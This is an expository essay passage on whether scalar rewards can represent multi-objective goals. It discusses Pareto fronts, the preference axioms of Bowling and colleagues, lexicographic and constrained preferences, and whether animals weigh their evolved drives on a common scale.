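Lu, Herman and Yu prove in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (ICLR 2023) that the set of average returns of stationary policies is convex, which means that if two average returns are achievable, so is every point on the line between them. It follows that every policy on the Pareto front is optimal for some set of non-negative weights. The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions and a discounted return. They write that for more than a decade researchers had believed these returns form irregular shapes, and that this was the key reason for thinking weighted sums inadequate.

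A stationary policy determines how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a one-to-one match between policies and these frequencies, at least for states the agent can reach. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) show in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* that the expected return is the sum of the frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. The frequencies have to balance, because an agent can act in a state only as often as it starts or arrives there. If two sets of frequencies meet this condition, so does their average, which therefore belongs to some stationary policy. That policy's returns are the average of the other two policies' returns.

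Lu and colleagues acknowledge that theorists of constrained decision problems had already proved that the set of these frequencies is convex. According to *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024), policies that use the agent's history don't enlarge the set of average returns either. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that when agents are judged by their long-run average costs on K objectives, the best policy under any strictly increasing utility of those averages is a mixture of at most K deterministic policies. The taxi has two objectives, so it needs to mix at most two deterministic policies.

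The convexity result shows that the critics' claim about weights holds only for agents that are not allowed to choose at random. Three of the critics, Vamplew, Roijers and Dazeley, had stated this condition years earlier in the survey by Roijers and colleagues. The survey explains that a mixture of deterministic policies can dominate any policy in a dent. It concludes that computing the full Pareto front is necessary only if policies must be deterministic and the utility function may be nonlinear. The footnote in "Scalar reward is not enough" omits the condition that policies must be deterministic.

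However, random choice is sometimes unacceptable. Roijers and colleagues mention a doctor who would have to flip a coin to choose a patient's treatment. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes a reservoir whose controller might randomly open the gates and flood the town below. When random choice is ruled out, the dents remain, and weighted sums miss the policies in them.

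### Why the right weights can still fail

Even where random choice is acceptable, knowing that suitable weights exist may not help. The coin flip is optimal for the taxi if the weights are exactly 0.4 and 0.6, but both extremes then tie with it at 1.2. If the weight on A rises to 0.41, only (3, 0) is optimal, and if it falls to 0.39, only (0, 2) is.

Lu and colleagues identify two practical problems. Most learning algorithms favour deterministic policies, but almost all points on the Pareto front require random ones. The weights for those points are also numerically impossible to hit exactly, and even with the right weights, an algorithm would return an arbitrary choice among the policies that tie for the highest weighted sum.

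The proposed remedy is to add a bonus for randomness to every objective. The front then curves outwards, so each set of weights has a single best point. Suppose a simplified taxi decides only which neighbourhood to serve, and its bonus is half the entropy (a standard measure of randomness) of its choice. It should serve A 73% of the time when the weight on A is 0.5, 50% when it is 0.4, and 27% when it is 0.3. Without the bonus, the taxi would jump from always serving A to always serving B as the weight on A fell.

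In tests on four simulated walking robots, an algorithm with this bonus did better than earlier methods based on weighted sums. Lu and colleagues also varied the size of the bonus in one of these tasks and found that too large a bonus lowered final performance. The bonus depends on the agent's probabilities of choosing each action, not only on the action it takes, so it is not a Markov reward in the ordinary sense.

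Nonlinear utility functions also have practical problems. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests of several in PPO, a widely used learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. The functions interfered with this limit and consistently made performance worse.

When an agent applies a nonlinear utility function to average returns estimated from a limited sample, the result is generally biased. Earlier methods therefore needed more experience than ordinary reinforcement learning to reach the same accuracy. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a correction that removes this disadvantage for concave utility functions, which favour balance. With the correction, halving the error takes about four times as much experience, as it does with a single reward. The need for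 extra experience therefore came from the earlier methods, at least for concave functions.

### Score each outcome, or score the average?

The coin flip's average return of (1.5, 1) beats (1, 1), but every shift ends with either (3, 0) or (0, 2), so one neighbourhood gets no rides. Whether the coin flip is better depends on whether the utility function is applied before or after averaging. The expected scalarised return is the average of the utilities of individual outcomes, and the scalarised expected return is the utility of the average outcome. The table uses the product of the two returns as the utility function.

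| Policy | Average return | Average of the products | Product of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve only A | (3, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| One ride in each | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Serve only B | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin flip | (1.5, 1) | 0 | 1.5 |

Applying a linear utility function, such as a weighted sum, before or after averaging gives the same result, but with a nonlinear function the two orders can favour different policies. *AETDICE* (2026) offers a single framework for both, but a designer still has to decide which one to use.

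If utility applies to each outcome, (1, 1) has a utility of 1 and the alternative has 0. A scalar reward can express this preference, but the taxi's state has to include the number of rides it has given in each neighbourhood. The taxi's only reward is the product of these two totals, which it receives at the end of the shift. Peng and colleagues prove that the best action then depends only on the current state, the totals so far and the time left.

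Peng and colleagues' algorithm rounds the possible totals to a grid to keep their number manageable. For smooth utility functions and a fixed number of objectives, it comes provably close to the best policy. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) cites a general construction by Cai and colleagues (2023) that converts any problem of this kind into one with a larger state and a scalar reward.

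So a weighted sum of rides misses (1, 1), but other scalar rewards can capture it. Silver and colleagues' remark about weighted combinations doesn't cover this taxi, but their hypothesis allows any scalar reward, including one that multiplies totals.

The taxi doesn't even need the totals, because a designer could reward it for a ride on the first move, a drive on the second and a ride on the third. Skalse and Abate (2023) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that every deterministic stationary policy is optimal under some scalar Markov reward. They consider this too easy a test, because an agent in a complex environment will rarely find the best policy, so the reward should also rank imperfect policies correctly. They prove that if a ranking of policies depends on several expected returns, a scalar Markov reward on the same states can reproduce it only if the ranking corresponds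 to a weighted sum of those returns.

If utility applies to the average outcome, the coin flip scores 1.5, and no other policy scores higher. A scalar reward can't rank the coin flip above both of the policies it mixes, whatever the state includes, because the coin flip's expected return is halfway between theirs. At best, all three tie. For example, if a reward gives 5 for serving A and 5 for serving B, the coin flip also gets 5. Strictly preferring the coin flip to both policies violates the independence axiom, one of the standard conditions for rational preference.

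Zahavy and colleagues, including Satinder Singh, who co-wrote "Reward is enough", prove a similar limit. Suppose an agent's goal is to visit all states and actions as evenly as possible, which may require it to act at random. No fixed reward has exactly the same best policies as this goal, because every fixed reward has at least one deterministic policy among its best.

A reward that changes during learning solves the problem. A second algorithm sets the reward in response to how the agent has behaved, and the average of the agent's successive policies approaches the goal. After the taxi worked a shift in A, the algorithm would raise the reward for rides in B, and after a shift in B it would do the opposite. The taxi would alternate between A and B, and its average would approach (1.5, 1). Although each reward is a scalar, this method doesn't meet the reward hypothesis's requirement that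 the agent maximise one fixed reward.

### An animal that lives once

If A stands for food and B for water, an animal that ends up with (3, 0) may die of thirst, even if its policy does well on average. Hayes and colleagues recommend scoring each outcome when a person will live with the result of a single run, like a patient who can choose a treatment only once. In their commuting example, being punctual on average is enough if the employer is flexible, but every journey has to go well if the employer fines each late arrival.

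Nine of the twelve critics helped write this guide. Its advice implies that an animal with one life should score each outcome before averaging, which is the criterion a scalar reward can express.

One argument for the other criterion is that an animal makes similar choices many times in its life. A squirrel forages every day, and a day with little food does no lasting harm if the next day brings more. The animal therefore experiences an average over many days.

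This is a good reason to look beyond a single day, but it doesn't require the utility of an average over possible lives. Suppose the taxi's three options are what an animal can gather in one day, and the product applies to its totals after ten days. Choosing the compromise, (1, 1), every day gives (10, 10), with a product of 100. Alternating between (3, 0) and (0, 2) gives (15, 10), with a product of 150. Choosing between those two by a coin toss each morning gives an average product of 135, and beats the daily compromise on average from the fourth day on. Alternation does better than both and involves no chance. Because the score applies to totals the animal actually accumulates, a scalar reward can make alternation strictly better than the daily compromise, provided that the state includes the totals.

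Roijers and colleagues give a similar example, adapted from one by the mathematician D. J. White. At each step, an agent chooses a reward of (3, 0), (0, 3) or (1, 1). With a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing (1, 1) gives a return of (10, 10), while alternating between the other two gives about (15.8, 14.2). Alternating gives a higher return on both objectives whenever the discount factor is above 0.5.

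How long an animal can go without food or water depends on how much its body can store. A product of ten-day totals would give a good score to five days without water followed by five days of plenty, which makes no sense for a squirrel. Keramati and Gutkin's reward avoids this problem because it counts the body's deviation from its set point at every step.

Averages also matter to animals that share. If one animal gathers (3, 0), another gathers (0, 2) and they divide everything equally, each is certain to receive (1.5, 1), so both criteria give this outcome the same score. Natural selection also averages over many lives, because many animals carry copies of the same genes, but that average is of fitness, which the critics distinguish from what an animal pursues.

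Mertens and colleagues, including Vamplew and Roijers, now argue that neither criterion is enough on its own, because one problem can involve effects on several timescales. They use the example of a monthly rota for three workers who handle toxic substances. A large dose can cause harm within a day, smaller doses can add up over a month, and low exposure can cause damage over years. The researchers trained one agent for each timescale and a fourth on all three together. The agent trained on each month's totals rotated the workers and kept all three near the monthly limit. The agent trained on the long-run average protected the two more experienced workers and gave the third a heavy dose. The combined agent favoured those two even more, which the researchers take as a sign that the company needs more staff or better protection.

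The experiment, presented as an illustration, used only three training runs per method. It does show that the choice of criterion can determine who is harmed. For a single body, though, long-term exposure is also a total, built up over years instead of a month. If the harms on the three timescales simply add up, one score for the worker's whole life can include them all, and a scalar reward can express that score once the state includes the doses so far.

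## What kinds of preference can no single reward represent?

No scalar reward can reproduce the preference of an agent that strictly prefers a coin flip between two policies to either policy alone, because that preference violates the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues prove that a scalar Markov reward can express a goal if and only if the goal satisfies five axioms, including independence. A richer state can repair a violation of one of them, temporal γ-indifference, but not of the other four. Critics who say that an animal's drives don't fit into one number therefore need to show that those drives violate at least one of these four.

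### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference between lotteries over histories. A history is a finite sequence of observations and actions, and a lottery assigns a probability to each of several histories. The goal does not refer to the environment, which only limits the lotteries an agent can obtain.

- Completeness requires the squirrel to compare any two lotteries. It may prefer a nut to a drink, prefer the drink, or value them equally, but it can't lack a view.
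- Transitivity rules out cycles. If the squirrel prefers a nut to a drink and a drink to a nap, it must prefer a nut to a nap.
- Independence means that a shared alternative makes no difference. If the squirrel prefers a nut to a drink, it also prefers a 90% chance of a nut to a 90% chance of a drink when both gambles carry the same 10% chance of meeting a hawk.
- Continuity requires a break-even point. If the squirrel ranks a feast above a snack and a snack above capture by a hawk, some gamble between the feast and capture must be exactly as good as the snack.
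- Temporal γ-indifference concerns what happens when an experience, such as an hour of hiding in the nest, comes before everything else. The hour may weaken the squirrel's preferences between possible futures, but it must weaken them all by the same factor.

The last condition needs a precise statement. Write t for the first step, γ(t) for its discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1, and t·A for the future A with t placed before it. The squirrel must then be indifferent between these two lotteries:

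- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

Suppose the squirrel values A at 10 and B at 6, the hour of hiding is worth 2 in itself, and its discount factor is 0.5. Then t·A is worth 2 + 5 = 7 and t·B is worth 2 + 3 = 5, so the hour halves the difference between the futures from 4 to 2. With a probability of 2/3, both lotteries are worth about 6.67. If the discount factor were 1, the condition would require a squirrel with an equal chance of A or B not to mind which of them the hour precedes, even if it much prefers A.

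The theorem states that preferences satisfy all five conditions exactly when there is a reward r and a discount factor γ, both depending only on the current step, such that the value u of a history obeys

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

and the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value. This is the ordinary return, except that the discount factor may vary from step to step. A factor of 0 can mark the end of a task, and a factor of 1 means no discounting.

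The proof builds on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's result that preferences obeying their classical axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity) always maximise the expected value of some function u. Bowling and colleagues set the value of an empty history to 0 and substitute that history for B in temporal γ-indifference. This gives the equation above, with r(t) equal to the value of t on its own.

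### Four conditions are enough for an agent that remembers

The classical axioms already guarantee a scalar reward if the reward may depend on the whole history. When step t follows history h, the agent receives the change in value:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Suppose a squirrel wants one meal and one drink, in either order. It values having neither at 0, a single meal or drink at 2, two meals or two drinks at 3, and one of each at 10. If each reward is the increase in value, the first meal earns 2. A drink after that earns 8, while a second meal earns 1. The rewards always add up to the value of the history so far, as the changes in an agent's score did for the objectives based on running totals.

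This squirrel satisfies the classical axioms but breaks temporal γ-indifference if its observations record only what it does. At the start it is indifferent between a meal and a drink, but after a meal it strictly prefers the drink. Under this axiom, a first step can weaken a preference but can't turn indifference into a preference. If the squirrel also observes its hunger and thirst, eating when hungry and eating when full are different steps and can earn different rewards.

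Bowling and colleagues warn that a limited agent may be unable to compute a reward based on the full history, because that requires complete memory. For food and water, though, hunger and thirst can stand in for most of that memory.

### Comparing rewards on the same states

Several well-known negative results address the narrower question of whether a Markov reward, which depends only on the environment's existing states, can express a task. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of histories. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. Doina Precup and Satinder Singh co-wrote both this paper and "Reward is enough".

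In one of their examples, there are two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each state. The squirrel that wants one meal and one drink faces the same problem if it visits two places that both offer food and water. Suppose a reward based only on the place and the action gives a total of 5 for eating and then drinking, and also 5 for drinking and then eating. The totals for eating twice and for drinking twice must then add up to 10, because they use the same four rewards. At least one of those totals must be 5 or more, so no such reward makes only the two balanced policies optimal. Another example is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

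Abel and colleagues also tested how common such tasks are. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and checked 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. However, a random set of policies is rarely something anyone would call a goal, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often natural goals have no suitable reward.

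Bowling and colleagues trace the two-state example to temporal γ-indifference, and cite later work by Abel and others that solves it with a simple addition to the state. They reject another of the 2021 examples, in which the task distinguishes between two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. The two policies produce identical histories, so on Bowling and colleagues' account neither can be preferred to the other.

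Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, compared scalar and vector rewards. With a vector reward, a policy is acceptable if its expected return meets a separate threshold for each entry. In Miura's version of the two-state example, one action earns (0, 0) and the other earns (1, −1), with thresholds of 2 and −8 and a discount factor of 0.9. If the agent alternates between the two states, never taking the second action gives (0, 0), which misses the first threshold, and always taking it gives (10, −10), which misses the second. Taking it in only one of the states gives about (5.3, −5.3) or (4.7, −4.7), and both are acceptable.

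Miura proves that a vector reward with thresholds can pick out any set of deterministic policies, provided no acceptable policy visits states and takes actions with the same frequencies as an unacceptable one. The vector may need as many entries as there are unacceptable policies. A scalar reward on the same states can't always do this, even with a threshold.

Vectors have this advantage only if the states are kept fixed. The squirrel needs a vector only if it can't tell whether it has eaten. Miura suggests that such sets of policies violate the independence axiom, but a squirrel that values histories by the numbers above satisfies it. Bowling and colleagues' diagnosis therefore fits this example better.

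Skalse and Abate also keep the states, actions and discount factor fixed. They apply their theorem about weighted sums to four ways of ranking policies by several expected returns: strict priority, the worst of the returns, the number of thresholds met, and one return subject to a limit on another. Except in trivial cases, such as a limit that every policy meets, no scalar Markov reward reproduces any of these rankings. Memory doesn't generally help, because the rankings depend on averages over possible histories, not on any single history.

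Memory does help a scalar reward represent aversion to risk. A squirrel might prefer 5 nuts for certain to an even chance of 11 nuts or none, although the gamble yields 5.5 on average. Valuing nuts by their square root would explain this preference, because the certain option scores 2.24 and the gamble averages 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that when the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markov reward on the same states can produce a return that is a curved function of the original return across all possible histories. Silver and colleagues list risk-averse utilities among the things a scalar reward can represent, but when rewards arrive over many steps, representing them generally requires a state that includes the total reward so far.

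Skalse and Abate's last class of goals depends on what an agent could do, even if it never does it. One example is the instruction to always be able to return to the starting point. A designer who knows the environment can find every place from which return is impossible and penalise the agent for entering it. But no single reward on the original states does this in every environment. If an animal could sense whether its way home was open, a reward that depends on that sense would be enough, though the animal would have to know its surroundings well to sense this.

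*The Reward Hypothesis is False* covers the same three classes of task and concludes that they disprove Sutton's hypothesis. That conclusion is stronger than the proofs support, because Sutton's hypothesis doesn't restrict the reward to a fixed set of states chosen in advance. The examples that remain counterexamples when the state includes more information are those that break a classical axiom.

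Silver and colleagues also write that, in principle, a suitably chosen reward can encode any behaviour. A reward can encode any single deterministic policy, but not every ranking of policies.

### Safety strictly before food

A lexicographic preference ranks objectives in strict order of priority. A squirrel that puts safety before food, for example, always takes the safer option and considers food only when two options are equally safe. The critics said that no scalar can represent such a ranking.

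The economist Gerard Debreu gave the standard counterexample in 1954. Suppose safety can take any value on a continuous scale, and a function u assigns every combination of safety and food a number in the right order. At each level of safety, one unit of food must score higher than none, which leaves a gap between the two numbers. Every gap contains a fraction (a ratio of two whole numbers). Gaps for different levels of safety can't overlap, because the safer option always scores higher, so each gap contains a different fraction. But there are more points on a continuous scale than there are fractions, so u cannot exist.

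The argument depends on safety being measured on a continuous scale. If safety comes in steps, a single reward can put it first by giving it a large enough weight. Suppose a squirrel can collect at most 50 nuts and either escapes a hawk or doesn't. A score equal to the number of nuts, minus 100 if the hawk catches the squirrel, ranks all outcomes correctly when they are certain, because even 50 nuts don't make up for capture.

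Probabilities reintroduce the continuous scale. Suppose one route has a 0.4% chance of capture and another has 0.5%. With a penalty of 100, the extra risk lowers the expected reward by only 0.1 nuts, so the more dangerous route scores higher if it yields one more nut. A larger penalty shrinks this problem, but no finite penalty removes it. Even with a penalty of a million, 50 extra nuts outweigh any added risk smaller than 1 in 20,000.

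A squirrel's preferences violate continuity if it ranks a feast above a snack and a snack above capture, but chooses the snack over any gamble between the feast and capture, however small the risk of capture. It switches to the feast only when the risk is zero, so no level of risk makes it indifferent between the snack and the gamble.

In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that, even without continuity, an agent whose preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence still maximises an expected utility, but that utility is a vector whose entries the agent compares in order of priority. Under these assumptions, any preferences that a scalar utility cannot represent must therefore involve strict priority.

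*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends Hausner's theorem to agents that collect rewards over time. It adds a memorylessness condition, under which past events don't change the agent's preferences about the future. The agent's reward is then a vector, and its discount factor is a matrix. At each step, the matrix can add part of the future's value in a higher-priority entry to a lower-priority one, but not the reverse.

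Hausner's theorem doesn't specify how many entries the vector has. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two are enough if the agent prefers any safe lottery to any lottery with a chance of one kind of disaster, and continuity holds among the safe outcomes. The first entry measures the probability of avoiding disaster, and the second ranks equally safe options by reward.

In one example, an agent has four steps to move on a small map where some states carry a 10% risk of disaster. From one starting point, it gives up a high reward on the right because the left is safer. From another, both directions are equally risky, so it goes right for the reward. To choose this way, the agent has to track both risk and reward.

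This matters less when the environment is known. With finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest nonzero difference in risk between them. A designer who knew that difference could choose a penalty large enough that the best policy under the scalar reward is also the best under strict priority. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler scalar reward may suffice when the environment is known and fixed. The same penalty may not work in another environment, and even in the known one it will misrank some randomised policies, because their risks can differ by arbitrarily small amounts.

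They also acknowledge that objectives that permit no trade-off may be uncommon in practice. A squirrel that gave survival strict priority would refuse to cross a branch for a week's food if crossing raised its lifetime risk of death by one part in a billion, unless going without the food were riskier.

### A limit on the average

Hamidi and Deacon objected that a drive with a lethal limit works as a condition the animal has to meet. The usual formal model is a constrained decision problem, in which an agent maximises one expected return while keeping others above fixed thresholds. Szepesvári (2020) gives a very small example in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*.

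There are two places, left and right, and two rewards, which can stand for a squirrel's food and water. On the left, the squirrel can stay and get nothing, or move right, which gains it 1 unit of food but loses it 1 unit of water. On the right, it can only stay, which gains it 1 unit of each. Only the first step counts. The squirrel wants as much food as possible on average, without losing water on average.

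Suppose the squirrel starts on the left with probability 0.75, and let p be the probability that it stays when it finds itself there. Then

expected food = 0.75(1 − p) + 0.25

expected water = −0.75(1 − p) + 0.25

Water stays at or above zero only if p is at least 2/3. Food falls as p rises, so the best policy has p = 2/3.

| Policy when on the left | Expected food | Expected water | Meets the limit |
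|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Stay with probability 2/3 | 0.50 | 0 | Yes |
| Always move | 1.00 | −0.50 | No |

The two rewards can be merged into one, food plus λ times water. On the left, moving then earns 1 − λ and staying earns 0. If λ is below 1, the squirrel should always move, and if it is above 1, it should always stay. If λ is exactly 1, the two actions tie, so every value of p is equally good. The policy with p = 2/3 is then among the best, but so is always moving, which breaks the limit. The same problem arises with any other scalar reward on these states, because it either makes one action better or makes the two tie. Szepesvári calls the belief that the right λ solves the problem "the scalarization fallacy".

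A learning agent can still reach the right policy with scalar methods if a second process keeps adjusting λ, raising it when the agent violates the limit and lowering it when there is room to spare. In Szepesvári's simulation of an even simpler problem, the agent settled on the correct mixture when λ changed faster than the policy, but the policy kept swinging between its two extremes when λ changed more slowly. Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis appears too limiting for problems with constraints, but that research on single rewards is still worthwhile because its methods carry over.

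The squirrel's preference breaks both independence and continuity. Staying on the left (no food, no water) meets the limit and moving (1 food, −1 water) doesn't, so the squirrel prefers to stay. If each option is mixed equally with a start on the right (1 food, 1 water), both mixtures meet the limit. The squirrel then prefers the mixture with moving, because it brings 1 unit of food on average and the mixture with staying brings 0.5. Independence fails because mixing both options with the same alternative reverses the squirrel's preference.

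The squirrel ranks starting on the right first, staying on the left second and moving last. A gamble between the best and worst of these always brings 1 unit of food. If the chance of the worst is at most one half, the gamble meets the limit and the squirrel prefers it to staying. If the chance is any higher, the gamble violates the limit and the squirrel prefers staying. No probability makes the squirrel indifferent between the gamble and staying, so its preferences violate continuity.

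Because independence fails, the right action depends on what could have happened but didn't. If the chance of starting on the left is 0.5 or less, a squirrel that finds itself there should always move. At 0.6 it should stay a third of the time, at 0.75 two thirds, and at 1 it should always stay. Its surroundings and its body are the same in every case, and only the chance that it would have started somewhere else differs.

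Bowling and colleagues consider this hard to defend. They propose a further condition, sequential consistency, which says that the best way to continue after a given history shouldn't depend on pasts that never occurred. Independence implies sequential consistency. Someone could doubt independence and still accept this weaker condition, but constrained problems violate both.

A limit on an average is also a poor model of death by thirst, because a squirrel that starts on the left can't drink the water it would have had on the right. There are three other ways to describe a lethal limit, and they have different consequences:

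- If death is very bad but not infinitely so, a finite penalty represents it and no axiom fails.
- If no gain justifies any added chance of death, the squirrel has a lexicographic preference, which breaks continuity but not independence.
- If the squirrel accepts any risk up to some ceiling, such as 1%, and none above it, the ceiling is again a limit on an average, and both axioms fail.

A lethal limit therefore rules out a scalar reward only if the animal treats the risk of death in one of the last two ways. We can't tell from the limit alone how the animal treats that risk, because dying of thirst is equally final in all three cases.

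Strict priority also leads to simpler optimal policies than a constraint does. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, under a standard discounting assumption, an agent with a lexicographic reward always has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state, as an agent with a scalar reward does. A constrained agent may have to choose actions at random, and its best policy may depend on the probabilities of the starting states. The researchers attribute the difference to the independence axiom, which lexicographic preferences satisfy.

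### When neither option is better

Completeness fails if an agent neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. The options are then incommensurable in the strongest sense, meaning they can't be compared at all. Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of justice and mercy as an example.

A small improvement can distinguish being unable to compare two options from being indifferent between them. If a squirrel were exactly indifferent between a nut and a drink, adding a crumb to the nut would make it prefer the nut. If it can't compare them, adding the crumb still leaves it with no preference.

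Suppose the squirrel prefers one bundle of food and water to another only if the first has more of one and no less of the other. It can't rank 3 units of food alone against 2 units of water alone. A scalar reward that adds food and water scores these bundles 3 and 2 and ranks the food first, while one that counts water double scores them 3 and 4 and ranks the water first. Both rewards agree with every preference the squirrel has, but they also add preferences it lacks. A vector reward without a utility function represents the incomplete ranking exactly, because it ranks one bundle above another only under the squirrel's own condition.

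The economist Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that a utility function can exist without completeness, under suitable versions of the remaining axioms. Whenever the agent prefers one lottery to another, the preferred lottery has the higher expected utility. But a lottery can have a higher expected utility than another without the agent preferring it.

A scalar reward can therefore guide an agent with incomplete preferences without representing those preferences. Maximising food plus water will never lead the squirrel to a bundle it considers worse than another available one. But an observer who inferred from its choices that it valued food and water equally would be wrong.

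Having no fixed exchange rate between food and water can also leave an animal worse off. Suppose the squirrel trades (3, 1) for (0, 2), then (0, 2) for (3, 0), and can't rank the two options in either trade. It never accepts anything it ranks lower than what it holds, but it ends up with the same food and less water. It could avoid this by remembering what it gave up, or by always weighing food against water in the same way, which would make it behave as if it had a scalar reward.

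### Are such goals irrational?

The standard defence of scalar reward is that goals which break the axioms are defective. Bowling and colleagues, for example, defend transitivity on the grounds that "no coherent goal can involve cyclical preferences". Experiments by Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others show that people's choices depart from the classical axioms. In reply, Bowling and colleagues argue that a goal is distinct from the behaviour used to pursue it, so someone who chooses inconsistently may still have a consistent goal and pursue it badly.

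This defence works better for some axioms than for others. It is hard to say what a squirrel with cyclical preferences would be trying to achieve. The case for independence is also strong, at least for a single animal, because the constrained squirrel lets its actions depend on a starting point it never had. But Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that independence once seemed an unlikely axiom and made people sceptical of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

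Continuity is harder to defend as a requirement of reason. An agent that refuses to trade any safety for food may be too cautious, but its preferences aren't contradictory, and it can rank every lottery, respect independence and find a policy that is best from every starting state. Completeness is also doubtful as a requirement, since an agent with no view about which of two options is better hasn't contradicted itself, even if it has to choose between them.

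Critics can also object that the defence changes the claim, because Sutton's hypothesis is about all goals. If only goals that satisfy the axioms count as goals, the hypothesis is true by definition. Bowling and colleagues avoid this problem by stating what the hypothesis requires without affirming or refuting it. Under their theorem, no scalar reward can represent the goal of someone who puts safety strictly first, even if that goal is called irrational.

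A designer can use the axioms as advice about which goals to give a machine, but natural selection has already set an evolved animal's drives. Bowling and colleagues mention that people may prefer $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but after 100 days take the $100 immediately rather than wait another day for the $110. If such reversals come from the drives themselves and not from mistakes in pursuing them, a single fixed reward misdescribes the animal, even if its preferences are unreasonable.

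## Do animals weigh their evolved drives on a common scale?

Whether one reward can describe an animal depends partly on how the animal chooses. If a squirrel trades food against safety at a consistent rate, after allowing for its hunger and thirst, a single number can represent both drives. This fails if the squirrel prefers A to B and B to C but C to A, or if no amount of food makes up for the slightest added danger. Biologists have looked for such patterns in monkeys, birds, worms and a slime mould, which has no brain.

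### Why selection for one thing builds many drives

Natural selection acts on fitness alone, but animals don't simply want descendants, because they can't sense their fitness and the result comes too late to learn from. A squirrel that hides its nuts badly in October may starve in February, and by then it can't tell which of its thousands of acts was the mistake. Hunger gives it feedback within hours, and pain within seconds.

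Singh and colleagues simulated this problem by searching for the reward that gives a learning agent the highest fitness. In one simulation, a bird lives among three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. The bird can't see the worm until they are on the same square. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The bird plans with a model of its world that ignores where it has already looked, so it expects worms where it found them before.

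The researchers tried rewards that combined eating with novelty, meaning an action the bird had not recently taken in the same place.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Average worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for eating got stuck and did far worse than one that moved at random. The best reward put most of its weight on novelty, which does not directly increase fitness but kept the bird searching.

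In the other simulation, an agent had to find two boxes, open one and eat the prey inside at the next step, before it escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best of the 54,000 reward functions that Singh and colleagues tried penalised hunger less while a box was half open (−0.01 per step instead of −0.05). The agent therefore practised opening the boxes while they were empty, and had learned how by the time prey appeared.

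The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, reach a similar conclusion by analysis. An agent that fully understood how the world works would do best by maximising its expected number of descendants, but one without that understanding does better if it also values intermediate acts such as eating and sex.

Selection can therefore favour several motives, but the best reward in both simulations was still a single number. For the bird, it was a weighted sum of two motives. The search covered only scalar rewards, so it didn't test whether a vector would have done better.

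The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson gave a different argument for several motives in *Unto Others* (1998). They asked how evolution would make parents look after their children. A parent might have only one ultimate desire (a desire for something for its own sake), for its own pleasure and freedom from pain, and help a crying child only because it believed that helping would make it feel better. Another parent might also want the child to be well for the child's own sake. Sober and Wilson argued that the second design is more reliable, because either desire can move the parent to act when the other fails. If each fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent, both fail only one time in a hundred.

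The philosopher Stephen Stich replied in 2007 that the single-desire design need not be so fragile. Its weak point is the parent's belief that helping leads to pleasure, which ordinary evidence might overturn. But selection could have fixed that belief, or something like it, so firmly that no reasoning could lead the parent to abandon it. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, since an exhausted parent may fail to notice the child, and then neither desire would lead it to help.

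This dispute is about how many things an animal wants for their own sake. Even if a parent has two ultimate desires, as in Sober and Wilson's example, it still has to decide whether to feed the child or itself.

### One body, one act at a time

The main argument for a common currency is that an animal has to choose between its drives, since it has one set of muscles and can't feed and flee at once. In 1975 the biologists David McFarland and Richard Sibly argued that all of an animal's motives compete for a "final common path", its behaviour, and so must be comparable. John McNamara and Alasdair Houston proposed in 1986 that the currency is the animal's expected future reproduction. A meal raises this by making starvation less likely, and a minute in the open lowers it by making capture more likely, so a biologist can compare the two. Cabanac (1992), in *Pleasure the common currency*, proposed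 instead that animals and people settle conflicts between motives by maximising pleasure.

In *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, Spurrett (2014) observes that researchers in many fields say animals have, or must have, a common scale for their drives, but disagree strikingly about what it measures. Two candidates are fitness and pleasure. A biologist can use fitness, in the sense of expected reproduction, to calculate what an animal ought to do, but the animal can't consult it directly. Pleasure would have to be something in the animal, and it is hard to test for. Cabanac measures an animal's pleasure by its choices, so his claim that animals choose what pleases them most can fail only if those choices are inconsistent.

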